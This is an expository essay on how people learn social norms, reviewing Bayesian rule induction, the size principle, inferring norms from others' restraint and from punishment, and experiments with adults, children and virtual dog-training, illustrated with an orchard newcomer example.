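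In one study, 480 adults saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided between two made-up groups called Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore an item of clothing such as a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers from the same group, each with the comment "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether other islanders, including a ribbon-wearer from the other group, were also breaking the rule. The group that provided the four examples made up 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the islanders.

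If the ban covers everyone and the examples are random, all four will come from a 20% minority with probability 0.2⁴, or one time in 625, and from an 80% majority about two times in five. A learner who follows the size principle and starts with equal priors should therefore be very confident that the rule applies only to the minority when all the examples come from it, and much less confident in the same conclusion about the majority. Participants' answers moved in the predicted direction, but they extended the rule beyond the group in the examples much more than the model predicted. The figures in the table are the probability or proportion of extending the rule in this way. In the last row there was no second group on the island, and Partington and colleagues did not run the 50% and 100% conditions with children.

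| Share of islanders in the group with the examples | Unbiased Bayesian learner | Adults | Children aged 5–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.39 | – |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 | – |

Ribbons were equally common in both groups, so a tendency to turn a group's habits into rules can't explain why the answers changed with the size of the group. This is good evidence that adults use something like the size principle to work out who a norm covers.

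The evidence from the 120 children is more mixed. Seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to the group in the examples 33% of the time when that group was a small minority, and 18% of the time when it was a large majority. Five- and six-year-olds did so 8% and 15% of the time, and mostly applied the rule to everyone regardless of group size. (These percentages exclude the 22% of children's trials in which they didn't apply the rule even to another member of the group in the examples.) When asked to state the rule in their own words, even the younger children showed some sensitivity to group size. Earlier studies had found that children as young as three and a half use this kind of statistical evidence to work out what somebody likes, so it is surprising that they start using it so much later to judge rules. Perhaps young children assume that rules apply to everybody but expect tastes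 to differ from person to person.

Partington and colleagues attribute the excess of inclusive answers to a prior that favours inclusive rules, possibly an overhypothesis that norms apply broadly unless one learns otherwise. Learners need some prior of this sort, because if they gave every logically possible rule the same prior, the size principle would favour a ban that applied only to the four islanders in the video. A few children stated similar rules, which applied only to certain members of the group and made up 5% of the rules stated.

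But a single prior doesn't fit the adults' answers very well. If the proportion of inclusive answers reflects the probability that people gave to the inclusive rule, the prior odds in its favour would have to be about 240 to 1 in the 20% condition, 10 to 1 in the 50% condition, and just over 2 to 1 in the other two. The adults had no reason to start with such different expectations. It seems more likely that group size mattered less to them than the size principle requires. If three in ten adults applied the rule to everyone regardless and the rest followed the unbiased model, the proportions would be 0.30, 0.34, 0.50 and 0.65, which roughly match the results. Averages can't show whether the adults divided like this, and other mixtures might fit as well.

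People also use evidence to decide whether a norm holds everywhere or only relative to some group. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols report experiments in which people took consensus about a moral claim as a sign that it was universally true. May compares this with an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month, then sees films in which it is a summer month. The child can make sense of the disagreement by concluding that July's season depends on the hemisphere.

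*Rational rules* (Nichols, 2021) also applies statistical learning to how newcomers treat actions that nobody has mentioned. People tend to assume that an action is permitted unless the group expressly prohibits it. Nichols thinks they could learn this from how others teach them. If a helpful keeper lists the things one mustn't do in the orchard and leaves out whistling, whistling is probably fine. Without this assumption, a cautious newcomer would avoid most actions that nobody had expressly allowed.

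### Whether the examples are random

The size principle depends on the examples being random draws from the cases the rule covers, and in daily life they often are not. Suppose the newcomer arrives in late autumn, when only the apples are ripe. Every scolding will be about apples, whether the keepers' rule covers all fruit or only apples. The examples then have the same probability under both rules, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many examples there are, and the newcomer learns nothing about whether the rule covers pears.

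A child could face the same problem when learning rules about causing and allowing harm. Perhaps adults scold children who hit but not those who stand by and let it happen, because adults notice only the hitting. If so, it would be a mistake to conclude from the lack of scolding that standing by is acceptable.

Learners can also reach the narrow rule without random examples. Suppose adults comment on half of the violations they see. If a child stands by in full view of an adult and the adult doesn't comment, this silence is twice as likely under the narrow rule as under the wide one. Three such silences favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1, just as three random examples did. This inference requires the child to know what the adult saw and how often adults let violations pass. But it fits the orchard well, where the newcomer spends all day seeing things that nobody objects to.

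Experiments on language have challenged the size principle more directly. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* describes a dispute over whether the principle explains how people learn patterns of syllables. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously* gives the argument that it does. With ten syllables, 100 three-syllable sequences end in a particular syllable and 100 begin with a repeated one, but only ten do both. A model by Frank and Tenenbaum predicts that infants who hear only sequences with both properties will learn the combined pattern because it is the narrowest.

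Endress doubted that people prefer narrow patterns as such. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* describes his experiment, in which participants heard spoken sequences whose last two syllables were the same. They then chose between monkey calls that followed this pattern and human syllables that didn't. The size principle seems to favour the monkey calls, because "the last two sounds match" is a narrower rule than "any human syllables", but participants preferred the human syllables. Frank replied that they preferred human speech whatever rule they had learned, and the review describes the matter as unsettled.

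Salience may also sway norm learners. If a keeper shouts at someone for picking apples on another plot at dusk with a red ladder, the newcomer may focus on the ladder. A grammar can account for this by giving noticeable features a higher prior, but then the prior explains effects that supporters of the grammar approach usually attribute to the size principle.

### How much calculation people have to do

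In *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, Fu (2023) agrees with Nichols that people acquire moral norms through general learning rather than a special moral faculty, but denies that this learning is Bayesian. Fu objects that the Bayesian theory doesn't specify how individuals acquire norms from their surroundings, and that the size principle and sensitivity to evidence aren't robust in moral thinking. Fu also objects that the theory is too demanding for ordinary people, who would have to set aside irrelevant biases and keep revising their beliefs as they get new evidence.

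The island results partly support the objection about robustness. Five- and six-year-olds hardly used the size of the group in their rule judgments, and adults used it less than they should have. Adults did take it into account, though, since their answers became steadily more inclusive as the group in the examples grew.

Defenders of Bayesian rule induction don't have to claim that people carry out the full calculation. Exact Bayesian updating is intractable even for tasks such as learning words, according to *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, so any workable mechanism has to be something else. Goodman and colleagues think that each person probably holds only one or a few rules at a time, and that more people hold the more probable rules. If 100 newcomers arrive at the orchard and the apple rule has a probability of 0.3 given the evidence, about 30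 of them will believe it. The spread of beliefs across the group then roughly matches the Bayesian probabilities, although no individual has weighed all the rules.

If newcomers hold only one rule each, many of them will be wrong and will need further evidence to find out. The number of examples an ideal Bayesian learner needs is therefore roughly a lower limit on the number real people need, rather than a forecast.

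### Instruction, purposes and innate knowledge

Nichols rejects the idea that children learn most rules by reinforcement. He thinks only a sadistic parent would train a child with rewards and punishments when it is possible to say what the rule is. May agrees that children learn many rules by being told, but warns against a false choice between instruction and reinforcement. Parents tell children not to lie and seldom explain the exceptions. Children may discover that white lies are acceptable by finding that nobody punishes them for telling one and that being told one doesn't hurt much. Nichols can accept this, since he claims only that reinforcement without any representation of rules can't explain people's moral judgments. A child who notices that white lies go unpunished could equally be treating this as evidence about the scope of the rule.

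May also points out that many common rules are wide. People wrong one another by failing to pay debts, answer emails, wash dishes or remember birthdays. The theory allows for such rules, because one reliable example of a blameworthy omission is enough to rule out the narrow reading. But children would have to hear such examples fairly often, and the more often they hear them, the weaker the case that most of the rules they learn are act-based. It would help to know how often adults reproach children for failing to do things.

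His objection about moral change matters less for an account of how newcomers learn. Many Americans became more accepting of gay people after discovering that someone they already loved was gay and resolving the inconsistency in their own views. No authority had shown them that the old rules had a different scope. This does look different from learning rules from examples, but these people were revising norms that a newcomer would still have to learn.

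Baron finds the participants' behaviour sensible if the rules are arbitrary, and even if they are laws, but thinks that moral rules should survive reflection about their purpose. For example, someone who has correctly learned the rule that only men may vote, and then asks what it is for, will have trouble finding a purpose that applies to men and not to women, and may conclude that the rule should change.

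Knowing a rule's purpose can also help people learn the rule as it stands. If the newcomer works out that the keepers want everyone to keep the harvest from their own trees, they can infer that they shouldn't shake a neighbour's branch so that the apples roll across the boundary, even if all the examples so far involved picking. The size principle, applied to those examples, would favour a ban on picking alone. A Bayesian learner could include purposes among the hypotheses and derive the rules from them, but the prior would then depend on what the learner knows about orchards and people as well as on the length of a rule.

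Partington and colleagues note that even three-year-olds have a subtle understanding of rules, though hardly anyone explains the scope of a rule to them. Nativists such as John Mikhail argue that because children know more than anyone has taught them, the distinctions they draw must come from an innate moral grammar. The size principle is a strong reply because it shows how a learner could infer a narrow rule from a few examples of violations, without anyone mentioning the cases that the rule leaves out.

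The size principle isn't a complete reply to nativists, however, because it helps a child choose between "do not cause this" and "do not cause this or let it happen" only if the child can already tell causing from letting happen. A nativist can say that this distinction is innate. Nichols can answer that children need it to understand physical events anyway, so it isn't specific to morality. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* argues that Bayesian models don't commit anyone to general-purpose learning, so a successful model wouldn't settle the dispute.

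Calculating how much evidence each rule requires could narrow the question of which rules people can learn from experience alone. Hsu and Chater (2010) did this for language by estimating how much speech a child would have to hear to learn particular restrictions. Some restrictions were easy to learn from experience alone, while others seemed to require further cues or innate constraints. Norms could well vary in the same way, with a rule against hitting being easy to learn from experience and the finer points of when one has a duty to rescue requiring something more.

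### Rules that the learner cannot consider

Bayesian rule induction assumes that the correct rule is in the hypothesis space, since examples can't raise a prior of zero. To explain why this matters for discovering new conventions, Köster and colleagues draw on the statistician Leonard Savage, who used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world you can always look before you leap, because you can list everything that might happen, while in a large world you sometimes have to cross that bridge when you come to it. Köster and colleagues hold that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, and that a group of people who can all act in unforeseen ways makes the world larger still.

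Their argument is strongest for groups that have no convention yet and must arrive at one by chance. The newcomer to the orchard has an easier task because the rule already exists, the keepers display it every day, and it is likely to resemble rules the newcomer has met elsewhere.

A more general reply is to use an open-ended grammar. The grammar of Goodman and colleagues gives a positive prior to each of the infinitely many rules it can express, so the learner doesn't need a list. The world can therefore be much larger than Savage's small world, but it is still limited because every rule has to use the available features. Suppose the keepers never pick from a tree in the year after the death of the person who planted it. If the newcomer doesn't know who planted which tree, no combination of plot, fruit, picker and time of day will express this rule, so its prior is zero.

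If the true rule depends on a feature the learner lacks, Bayes' rule doesn't reveal the problem. The posteriors of the available rules always add up to 1, so some wrong rule will look like the best candidate even if it fits badly, and the tolerance for outliers makes it easier to dismiss the misfits. A sensible newcomer would notice the exceptions piling up and look for a missing feature, but the theory doesn't include that step. Goodman and colleagues suggest that the set of features can grow because each learned concept can serve as a feature in later rules. A newcomer who has learned what a "mourning tree" is could then use the idea in other rules about mourning. The theory still needs to explain how the newcomer first came to notice mourning trees.

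Even a rule that the grammar can express may be hard to find. If the newcomer generated rules at random according to their priors, a rule with a prior of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ would come up about once in 17 million attempts. A practical learner has to use the examples to guide the search, and searching may take longer than weighing the rules it finds.

*Unveiling the Aha! moment* provides some evidence that this matters for people. Its simulated agent is given all the possible rules of a task at the start, so it should infer the right one as soon as it makes a correct guess, but people don't. The simplest explanation, according to the paper, is that people don't know the candidate rules beforehand and learn them gradually during the experiment. The agents of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also start with all their candidate rules, a space of 68, so they don't have to generate any.

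A learner who stores only the values of actions avoids the problem of zero priors, but must still notice the right features, such as whose plot a tree stands on.

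## Inferring a rule from what others do

In the experiments on the size principle, somebody told the learners which acts broke the rule. A newcomer to an orchard where everyone follows the rules isn't told this, and mostly sees keepers walk past fruit they would probably enjoy. Each time, the keeper may not want an apple, or may want one but leave it because of a rule.

Seeing one keeper leave the apples alone hardly helps the newcomer decide between these explanations, but seeing several do so helps a lot, because tastes differ from person to person and a rule applies to everyone. Suppose that three in ten people dislike apples and never pick them, that everyone else always picks if there is no rule, and that nobody picks if there is one. The newcomer initially gives the rule a probability of 0.05. After one keeper walks past without picking, the probability rises to 0.15. After six different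 keepers do so, it is 0.99, because without a rule all six would have to dislike apples, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,400. If the same keeper walks past six times, it stays at 0.15, because that one person's dislike of apples would explain all six walks.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people reason this way. (Tan is the Zhi-Xuan of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, whose rule-learning agents rely on the same idea.) On their account, people think of a norm as a constraint that everyone in a setting shares, whereas desires belong to individuals. Different people's actions are therefore evidence about the same norm, and a visitor doesn't have to work out every stranger's preferences. The assumption can mislead a newcomer if the keepers don't decide independently. If five of the six are just copying the first, their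 walks add very little evidence.

Even infants seem to give more weight to an action when two individuals each do it once than when one individual does it twice. Hennessy, Spelke and Powell (2025), in *Infants' recognition of social conventions*, showed 48 infants aged eight and nine months two groups of three animated circles. One group jumped and the other slid from side to side. Some infants saw two members of each group make their group's movement once each, and others saw one member make it twice. Then a member that had not yet moved took its turn. Infants who had seen two members act spent 54% of their looking time on the circle that broke with its group and 46% on the one that conformed, which suggests that the nonconforming circle surprised them more. Infants who had seen only one member act looked about equally at both.

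A second experiment, with 56 infants, complicates this. A single group member's jump was enough to create the expectation if the infants had first watched two circles from a separate group take turns jumping, but this did not carry over to sliding. When Hennessy and colleagues pooled the data from both experiments, infants' expectations depended on whether they had ever seen the movement shared, but not reliably on how many group members had made it. They conclude that infants learn which actions are conventional and then expect those actions in new groups. This is closer to forming an overhypothesis than to tallying individual tastes.

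### How much each act of restraint counts

Actual keepers are less consistent than those in the example. They sometimes pass up an apple for no particular reason, and sometimes take one despite the rule. A common way to model this is the softmax rule, under which people choose the better option more often, but not always:

P(option) = e^(value of the option / temperature) / sum of e^(value / temperature) over all options

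The temperature sets how erratic people are. At a high temperature they choose almost at random, and near zero they almost always take the better option. Suppose that an apple is worth 1 to every keeper, walking on is worth 0, breaking the rule costs 1, and the temperature is 1. Then

P(abstain | no rule) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.27

P(abstain | rule) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹⁻¹) = 0.50

Each abstention multiplies the odds of the rule by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86. Each theft multiplies them by 0.50/0.73, or 0.68. From a prior of 0.05, a run of abstentions has this effect:

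| Abstentions in a row | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.96 |

So about ten abstentions bring the newcomer to 95% confidence, even with no thefts or scoldings to observe. But the newcomer has reason to leave the apples alone well before that. If a scolding is certain whenever the rule exists, and is three times as bad as an apple is good, picking one is not worth the risk once the rule's probability passes one third, which happens after four abstentions.

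In this model, however, ten abstentions in a row would happen only about once in a thousand times, because breaking the rule lowers a keeper's utility by exactly as much as the apple raises it, so keepers who follow the rule still steal half the time. With the usual mixture of thefts and abstentions, the newcomer would need about 50 observations on average to become 95% confident. If nobody ever steals, that suggests a stricter rule. When breaking the rule lowers utility by 3, keepers abstain 88% of the time, five abstentions in a row are enough for 95% confidence, and a single theft multiplies the odds by 0.16. How fast the newcomer learns therefore depends partly on how strictly they expect people to follow rules.

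The calculation can mislead a newcomer when only some of the keepers share the rule. If six keepers from old families never pick next door and four recent arrivals always do, a newcomer who lumps them together gives the rule a probability of 0.32, even though it fully binds the six from old families. To see who is bound, the newcomer needs a further hypothesis, that the rule applies only to the old families.

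The calculation also simplifies by ignoring future rewards. A keeper may leave an apple because it will be riper next week, because there is a better tree ahead, or because they want to stay on good terms with a neighbour who could raid their own plot. If the newcomer considers only the apple's value today, they will attribute this restraint to the rule.

### How people judge norms about trays and litter

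Tan and Ong tested whether people's judgments follow this kind of inference. Their model has one actor, who either complies with a possible norm or doesn't, and one judge, who sees a violation and either objects or says nothing. Both have desires of their own, and the same norm may influence both. The probability of the norm after seeing what the actor does has to allow for the possibility that the actor wanted to do it anyway:

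P(norm | action) ∝ P(norm) × [P(wants to | norm) × P(action | wants to, norm) + P(doesn't want to | norm) × P(action | doesn't want to, norm)]

In this version, a norm affects people's actions both directly and by changing what they want. Tan and Ong compared it with two other versions. In one, norms affect actions but not desires, roughly like Kant's distinction between duty and desire. In the other, norms affect actions only by changing desires, as David Hume's view of motivation would suggest. They also tried leaving out either norms or desires.

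Tan and Ong recruited 200 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In one story, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant and leaves the tray on the table while Casey watches. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street while Darcy watches. Some participants estimated how likely a norm of returning trays was to begin with, how likely Bailey was to want to return the tray, and how likely Bailey was to return it with and without the norm. The researchers used these answers to set the probabilities in their models. About 50 other participants per story judged how likely the norm and the desires were after particular actions, and the researchers compared those judgments with the models' predictions.

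People's beliefs moved in the directions that Bayes' rule predicts. They thought the norm less likely after a violation and more likely again if the onlooker objected. These are the correlations between each model and the participants' average judgments:

| Model | Returning a tray | Not littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
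| Norms affect actions only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the first model. Participants said that a norm would change what people wanted, which counts against the second model, and that it would change what people did even if their desires stayed the same, which counts against the third. The littering results also count against the third model, which made the norm too probable after Avery littered because it attributed the littering mainly to Avery's wish to litter. But in the tray story, the first model did worse than both rivals and no better than a model without any norm. Tan and Ong suspect that people think about norms too differently for the averages to identify one model.

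High correlations are also fairly easy to get here, because there were only eight kinds of judgment per story and a model that correctly predicts the direction of each change will do well. The study is good evidence that people weigh norms against desires when they explain behaviour, but weaker evidence that they do so using the model's exact calculation.

It also leaves out much of what the newcomer has to do. The study had only one actor, so it didn't test whether people combine the restraint of many individuals. Participants read a statement of the norm and judged how likely it was, so they didn't have to come up with it. Many were sure the norm existed before they saw anyone act, which left little room for their confidence to rise. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in a setting so strange that participants have no idea what the norms might be.

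### Children who correct a puppet

Newly invented games come close to such a setting. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, taught some to 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. In a game called "daxing", an experimenter pushed a block across a board with a bat until it fell into a gutter, and treated tilting the board as a mistake. A hand puppet called Max then said he was going to dax, and tilted the board. In the control version, the experimenter presented pushing and tilting as equally good options, and before tilting the board Max said only that he was going to show the child something. Each child did two tasks of each kind.

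The three-year-olds objected in normative terms, such as "It does not go like this!", significantly more often when tilting was a mistake. The two-year-olds showed the difference only when the researchers also counted plain commands such as "Take the stick!" In a second study, another 24 three-year-olds all learned the game, and Max then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children objected much more if he had said he was joining the game than if he had said he would rather build. Max did the same thing in both cases, so the children weren't just objecting to an action they disliked.

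*Young children's protest* (Brandl, Esken and colleagues, 2015) examines what this method can reveal about children's understanding of norms. In the condition that produced more protest, Max announced one thing and did another, so the children may have been correcting the mismatch. The experimenter had also taught the children which action was right, so the study doesn't show that they can infer a norm from what others do.

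In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested whether three-year-olds infer a rule from an adult's action when nobody states one. The adult never named a game or called anything right or wrong, and a puppet, Max, said only "Now I have that" before doing something different. For half of the 64 children, the adult handled the objects as if they were familiar, while for the others the adult looked puzzled and seemed to make up the action on the spot. Children protested against Max's action in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult seemed to know the objects, and in 1.13 when the adult seemed to be improvising. It made no difference whether the adult made eye contact and addressed the child by name or was a stranger working alone at another table.

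Even when children had copied the action fully, they protested more often if the adult had seemed to know the objects (70% of tasks) than if the adult had seemed to improvise (42%). Schmidt and colleagues checked this because children also copied the adult more often when the adult seemed to know the objects, so they might have protested only because they wanted Max to do what they had just done.

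Children sometimes infer norms that don't exist. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 48 three-year-olds. In both, an adult pulled objects out of a bag, laughed in surprise and did something pointless with them once, such as pushing one object along with another. In the second experiment, the adult pulled rubbish, including a damaged snail shell and crumpled cardboard, out of a rubbish bag. The averages below are again out of four tasks.

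| How the adult performed the action | First experiment | Second experiment (rubbish) |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose, for the child to see | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| On purpose, apparently unaware of the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| By accident ("Oops!") | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Children protested more after deliberate actions than after accidents, even though nothing suggested there was a right way to push a snail shell. Schmidt and colleagues call this "promiscuous normativity" and think children may be too quick to infer from one person's action that everyone ought to do the same.

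### Bayesian updating or only fast learning

These children had received no approval or punishment for the actions, and hadn't seen anyone else receive any, so stored values can't easily explain why they objected. The warm-up tasks did encourage them to correct Max's mistakes, but that would have increased protest in every condition. Still, children could learn a norm without sanctions and without updating the probabilities of rules.

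A Bayesian learner should be more confident that a norm exists after seeing evidence that is more probable if there is one. The order of the results fits this prediction, since children protested most after actions that looked familiar, less after improvised ones and hardly at all after accidents. But children would produce the same order if they followed a much simpler principle, such as "do what adults do on purpose, especially if they seem to know what they are doing". To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the amount of evidence and measure how sure the children were before and after seeing it, but Schmidt and colleagues showed each child only one example of each action.

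A single example is also very weak evidence. If it is as strong as an abstention in the orchard, a learner who ends up thinking the norm more likely than not must have given it a probability of at least 0.35 beforehand. That seems high for a norm about rubbish, but it might be reasonable for a three-year-old, since many of the odd things that adults do on purpose, such as putting the fork on the left, do follow a norm. In that case the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, and a Bayesian model can fit almost any result unless researchers measure the prior separately, as Tan and Ong did.

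The rate of protest can't be used to measure the strength of a child's belief in a norm either. In the rubbish experiment, children protested in less than a quarter of the tasks that followed deliberate actions. Some of those who didn't protest may not have inferred a norm, but others may have been too shy to speak up. Rakoczy and colleagues found that children who intervened more in the warm-up tasks also protested more later.

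In two preregistered studies, *Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs*, Deutchman, Sansom and colleagues (2026) told 234 American children aged six to nine that a behaviour was common or uncommon, and asked them what one should do and whether the behaviour was morally good or bad. On average, hearing that a behaviour was common influenced the children's ratings more than hearing that it was uncommon, except when the behaviour was a matter of personal preference.

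The second study also questioned the same children before and after they received the information. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the children did not consistently change their earlier beliefs. When they did, how much they changed them depended on the question, the type of behaviour and how common the behaviour was.

This counts against the simplest Bayesian account, in which any relevant information moves everyone's belief in the same direction. It doesn't rule out Bayesian updating, because someone who is nearly certain should hardly move. In the orchard example, an abstention that raises a belief from 0.25 to 0.38 would raise a belief of 0.99 only to 0.995, which wouldn't show on a rating scale. Some children may also have thought that what other people do has no bearing on what is right. Adults seem to update more reliably. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People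 Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, conclude from six studies with 2,671 participants that people revise their views about what one should do when they learn how common a behaviour is.

Together, the studies with children are good evidence that children can learn norms quickly from others' behavior, but not that they do so by Bayesian updating. The adults' judgments about trays and litter come closer to showing Bayesian updating, because the researchers measured the priors and likelihoods and then checked the result.

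### When a regularity is not a norm

The main objection to inferring rules from conduct is that a regularity is not necessarily a norm. People often don't do something because they dislike it, it is dangerous or they never get the chance, rather than because a rule forbids it. Tan and Ong note that people can learn regularities simply by observing them, but set aside the step from what people do to what they should do as a separate question.

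The softmax calculation is open to this objection because it assumes that an apple is worth the same to every keeper, so without a rule a keeper would abstain only by chance. Now suppose that the tree may have a wasps' nest in it, also with a prior of 0.05, and that wasps deter keepers exactly as much as a rule would. After ten abstentions, the rule and the wasps each have a probability of 0.49. Another hundred abstentions wouldn't help the learner distinguish them, because both explanations make abstention equally likely. A learner who adopts a practice once enough people follow it would have the same problem.

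The newcomer needs observations that are likely under one explanation and unlikely under the others. Three of these would be easy to make in the orchard:

| Why neighbours leave the apples | Does the owner pick them? | Do neighbours pick them if the owner invites them to? | Do neighbours eat the same variety at home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a rule against picking on another's plot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
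| Everyone dislikes this variety | No | No | No |
| There are wasps in the tree | No | No | Yes |
| The apples are out of reach without a ladder | With a ladder | With a ladder | Yes |
| Neighbours fear that the owner will retaliate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Seeing the owner fill a basket from the tree makes wasps and a general dislike of the fruit very unlikely explanations. Seeing a neighbour walk past with a ladder rules out the explanation that the fruit is too high to reach. The newcomer should also ignore passers-by who could not have picked any, for example because their arms were full, since they would have walked past anyway. Restraint is better evidence when it involves some sacrifice. In Tan and Ong's introductory example, a cafeteria customer walks to the far end of the room to return a tray, which few people would do for pleasure.

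The last row of the table is a harder case, because someone who is merely prudent behaves just like someone who follows a rule. They would act differently only when the owner couldn't find out or retaliate, perhaps on their last day before moving away. The difference may not matter much to a newcomer who just wants to stay out of trouble. It is worse for the newcomer to think people are avoiding wasps when they are following a rule, because the newcomer would then take fruit from the next tree without wasps.

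Even if the newcomer rules out all these alternatives, the keepers might still have no view about what others should do. In Bicchieri's terms, conduct is direct evidence for an empirical expectation but only indirect evidence for a normative one. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes measuring the two separately by asking children how many people in their neighbourhood would recycle, drop litter or keep a library book forever, and then whether each of these things was ever OK.

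Children's behaviour can also reveal which of the two expectations they hold. When infants look longer at a circle that slides while its group jumps, this shows only that they expected it to jump. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) regard spontaneous protest at somebody else's mistake as evidence that a child grasps a norm, because the child applies it to anyone, not only to themselves. The six- to nine-year-olds also seem to know that some regularities aren't norms, since hearing that a personal preference was common didn't affect their ratings in the same way. The newcomer could look for similar signs among the keepers, such as a keeper objecting when somebody picks from a neighbour's trees, even though the keeper's own trees are at the other end of the orchard. Taste, wasps and fear of retaliation don't explain that objection very well.

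## Reading punishment as a message about the rule

When a keeper shouts at somebody for picking from a neighbour's tree, the shout is a sanction, and everyone within earshot also learns what the keeper disapproves of. Learning from sanctions therefore need not be model-free. A newcomer who thinks in terms of rules can treat the shout as evidence about the rule, and it may be much stronger evidence than seeing a keeper walk past an apple.

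Suppose, with invented figures, that the newcomer gives the rule against picking from another person's plot a probability of 0.2. A fair-minded keeper who sees somebody do it shouts 80% of the time if the rule exists and 5% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps because he is in a bad mood. A single shout then raises the probability of the rule to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04), or 0.8. The model-free learner in the earlier example stopped only after seven punished thefts, whereas this learner needs only one, which can be somebody else's.

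This calculation assumes that the keepers' shouting tracks the rule and that the newcomer interprets it that way. Researchers have studied the first assumption more thoroughly than the second.

### Praise that leads a learner in circles

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked people to train virtual dogs. The dog starts in the bottom-left corner of a yard laid out as a three-by-three grid of tiles, and the house is in the top-right corner. The dog should follow the path up the left side and along the top to the house, and keep off the other four tiles, which are garden.

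They compared two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising learner chooses whatever will bring it the most praise and treats in the long run. An action-signalling learner treats each response as a clue to what the teacher wants, and updates the probability of each possible target behaviour:

P(target | responses so far) ∝ P(target) × P(first response | target) × P(second response | target) × …

This is Bayesian rule induction, except that the learner infers what the teacher wants instead of a rule. When the lesson is a single choice, such as which of two levers to press, both learners end up doing the same thing, but they behave differently when the teacher praises partial progress.

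Suppose the teacher gives +0.5 for every correct step, −0.5 for every wrong one and +1 for entering the house. Walking straight home earns 2.5. But the dog could go up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden to where it started. The teacher rewards four of those steps, including the one out of the garden, and punishes two, so the loop earns +1. With ten steps available, a reward-maximising dog does better to go round once and then walk home, for a total of 3.5. With unlimited time, it may keep circling and never go home.

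The action-signalling dog has no reason to walk in loops. If the teacher praises right steps 90% of the time and wrong steps 10% of the time, praise for going up from the first tile raises the probability that "up" is correct there from 0.5 to 0.9. Praise for the same step a second time raises it to about 0.99. After that, the dog learns almost nothing from more praise for that step, and it doesn't seek praise for its own sake.

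Similarly, if the orchard's keepers thanked the newcomer for each stray apple brought back to its owner, a newcomer who cared only about thanks would take apples at night and return them in the morning.

A teacher can prevent the loop by praising only arrival at the house, or by punishing the steps into the garden severely enough to cancel the praise. People who think of praise as an incentive should do one or the other. In the first experiment, 39 participants responded to 24 single steps, each by a different dog, on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Thirty-six of them gave responses that would reward a dog for going in circles. That count relies partly on what the participants said a dog would put up with for a treat. The round trip through the garden earned 1.20 on average. The result hardly changed when the scale offered only physical responses (36 of 40 participants)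 or only verbal ones (35 of 40).

People may praise early progress generously and mean to stop later. In a follow-up, they did cut back their praise, but slowly, and they were still praising each correct step at the end. The dog improved over several days whatever the participants did, and the round trip still earned 0.67 on the last day. When another group first saw seven days of perfect performance, the round trip earned 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero.

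The last three experiments are the most informative because the learners actually learned from feedback. Each of 540 participants trained one of six learning algorithms, which appeared on the screen as a dog or a four-year-old boy. Participants taught the action-signalling learners the whole task. The reward-maximising learners mostly learned to stay on the path but often kept walking about on it to collect praise. Participants didn't reduce their praise for partial progress when a learner exploited it. A simulated teacher who rewarded only arrival and punished missteps trained all six algorithms, so participants could have succeeded.

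This is strong evidence that people don't design their praise and punishment for a pure reward-maximiser. The evidence that they use the code the action-signalling model assumes is weaker. In the first experiment, 15 participants rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. Their praise would mislead a learner who took it to mean "right direction".

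The experiments also tested teachers, and the learners were computer programs. Ho and colleagues reason that children and dogs probably read feedback as a message, since people manage to train them. That is plausible, but a learner who treats feedback only as pleasant or unpleasant can also master simple lessons, and parents explain things as well. Older studies they describe offer better evidence about human learners. In those studies, people who believed a teacher knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because they thought a teacher who praises an easy success doesn't expect much. A learner who simply added up pleasant and unpleasant experiences wouldn't react like that.

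### What remains when the praise stops

Two years earlier, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) had argued on theoretical grounds in *Social is special* that learners should treat praise and punishment as information about the value of an action. In one of their examples, a mentor praises a student, Allen, for writing short, clear sentences. Allen keeps writing this way after he graduates, even though the mentor no longer reads his work. If he had wanted only the praise, he should have stopped, just as a forager stops using a path that no longer leads to honey.

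They distinguish two things a learner can learn from a teacher. A girl whose father praises her for sharing toys may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships. Or she may come to find sharing rewarding in itself, and may then also look for new ways to share. Either way, she keeps sharing when her father is out of the room.

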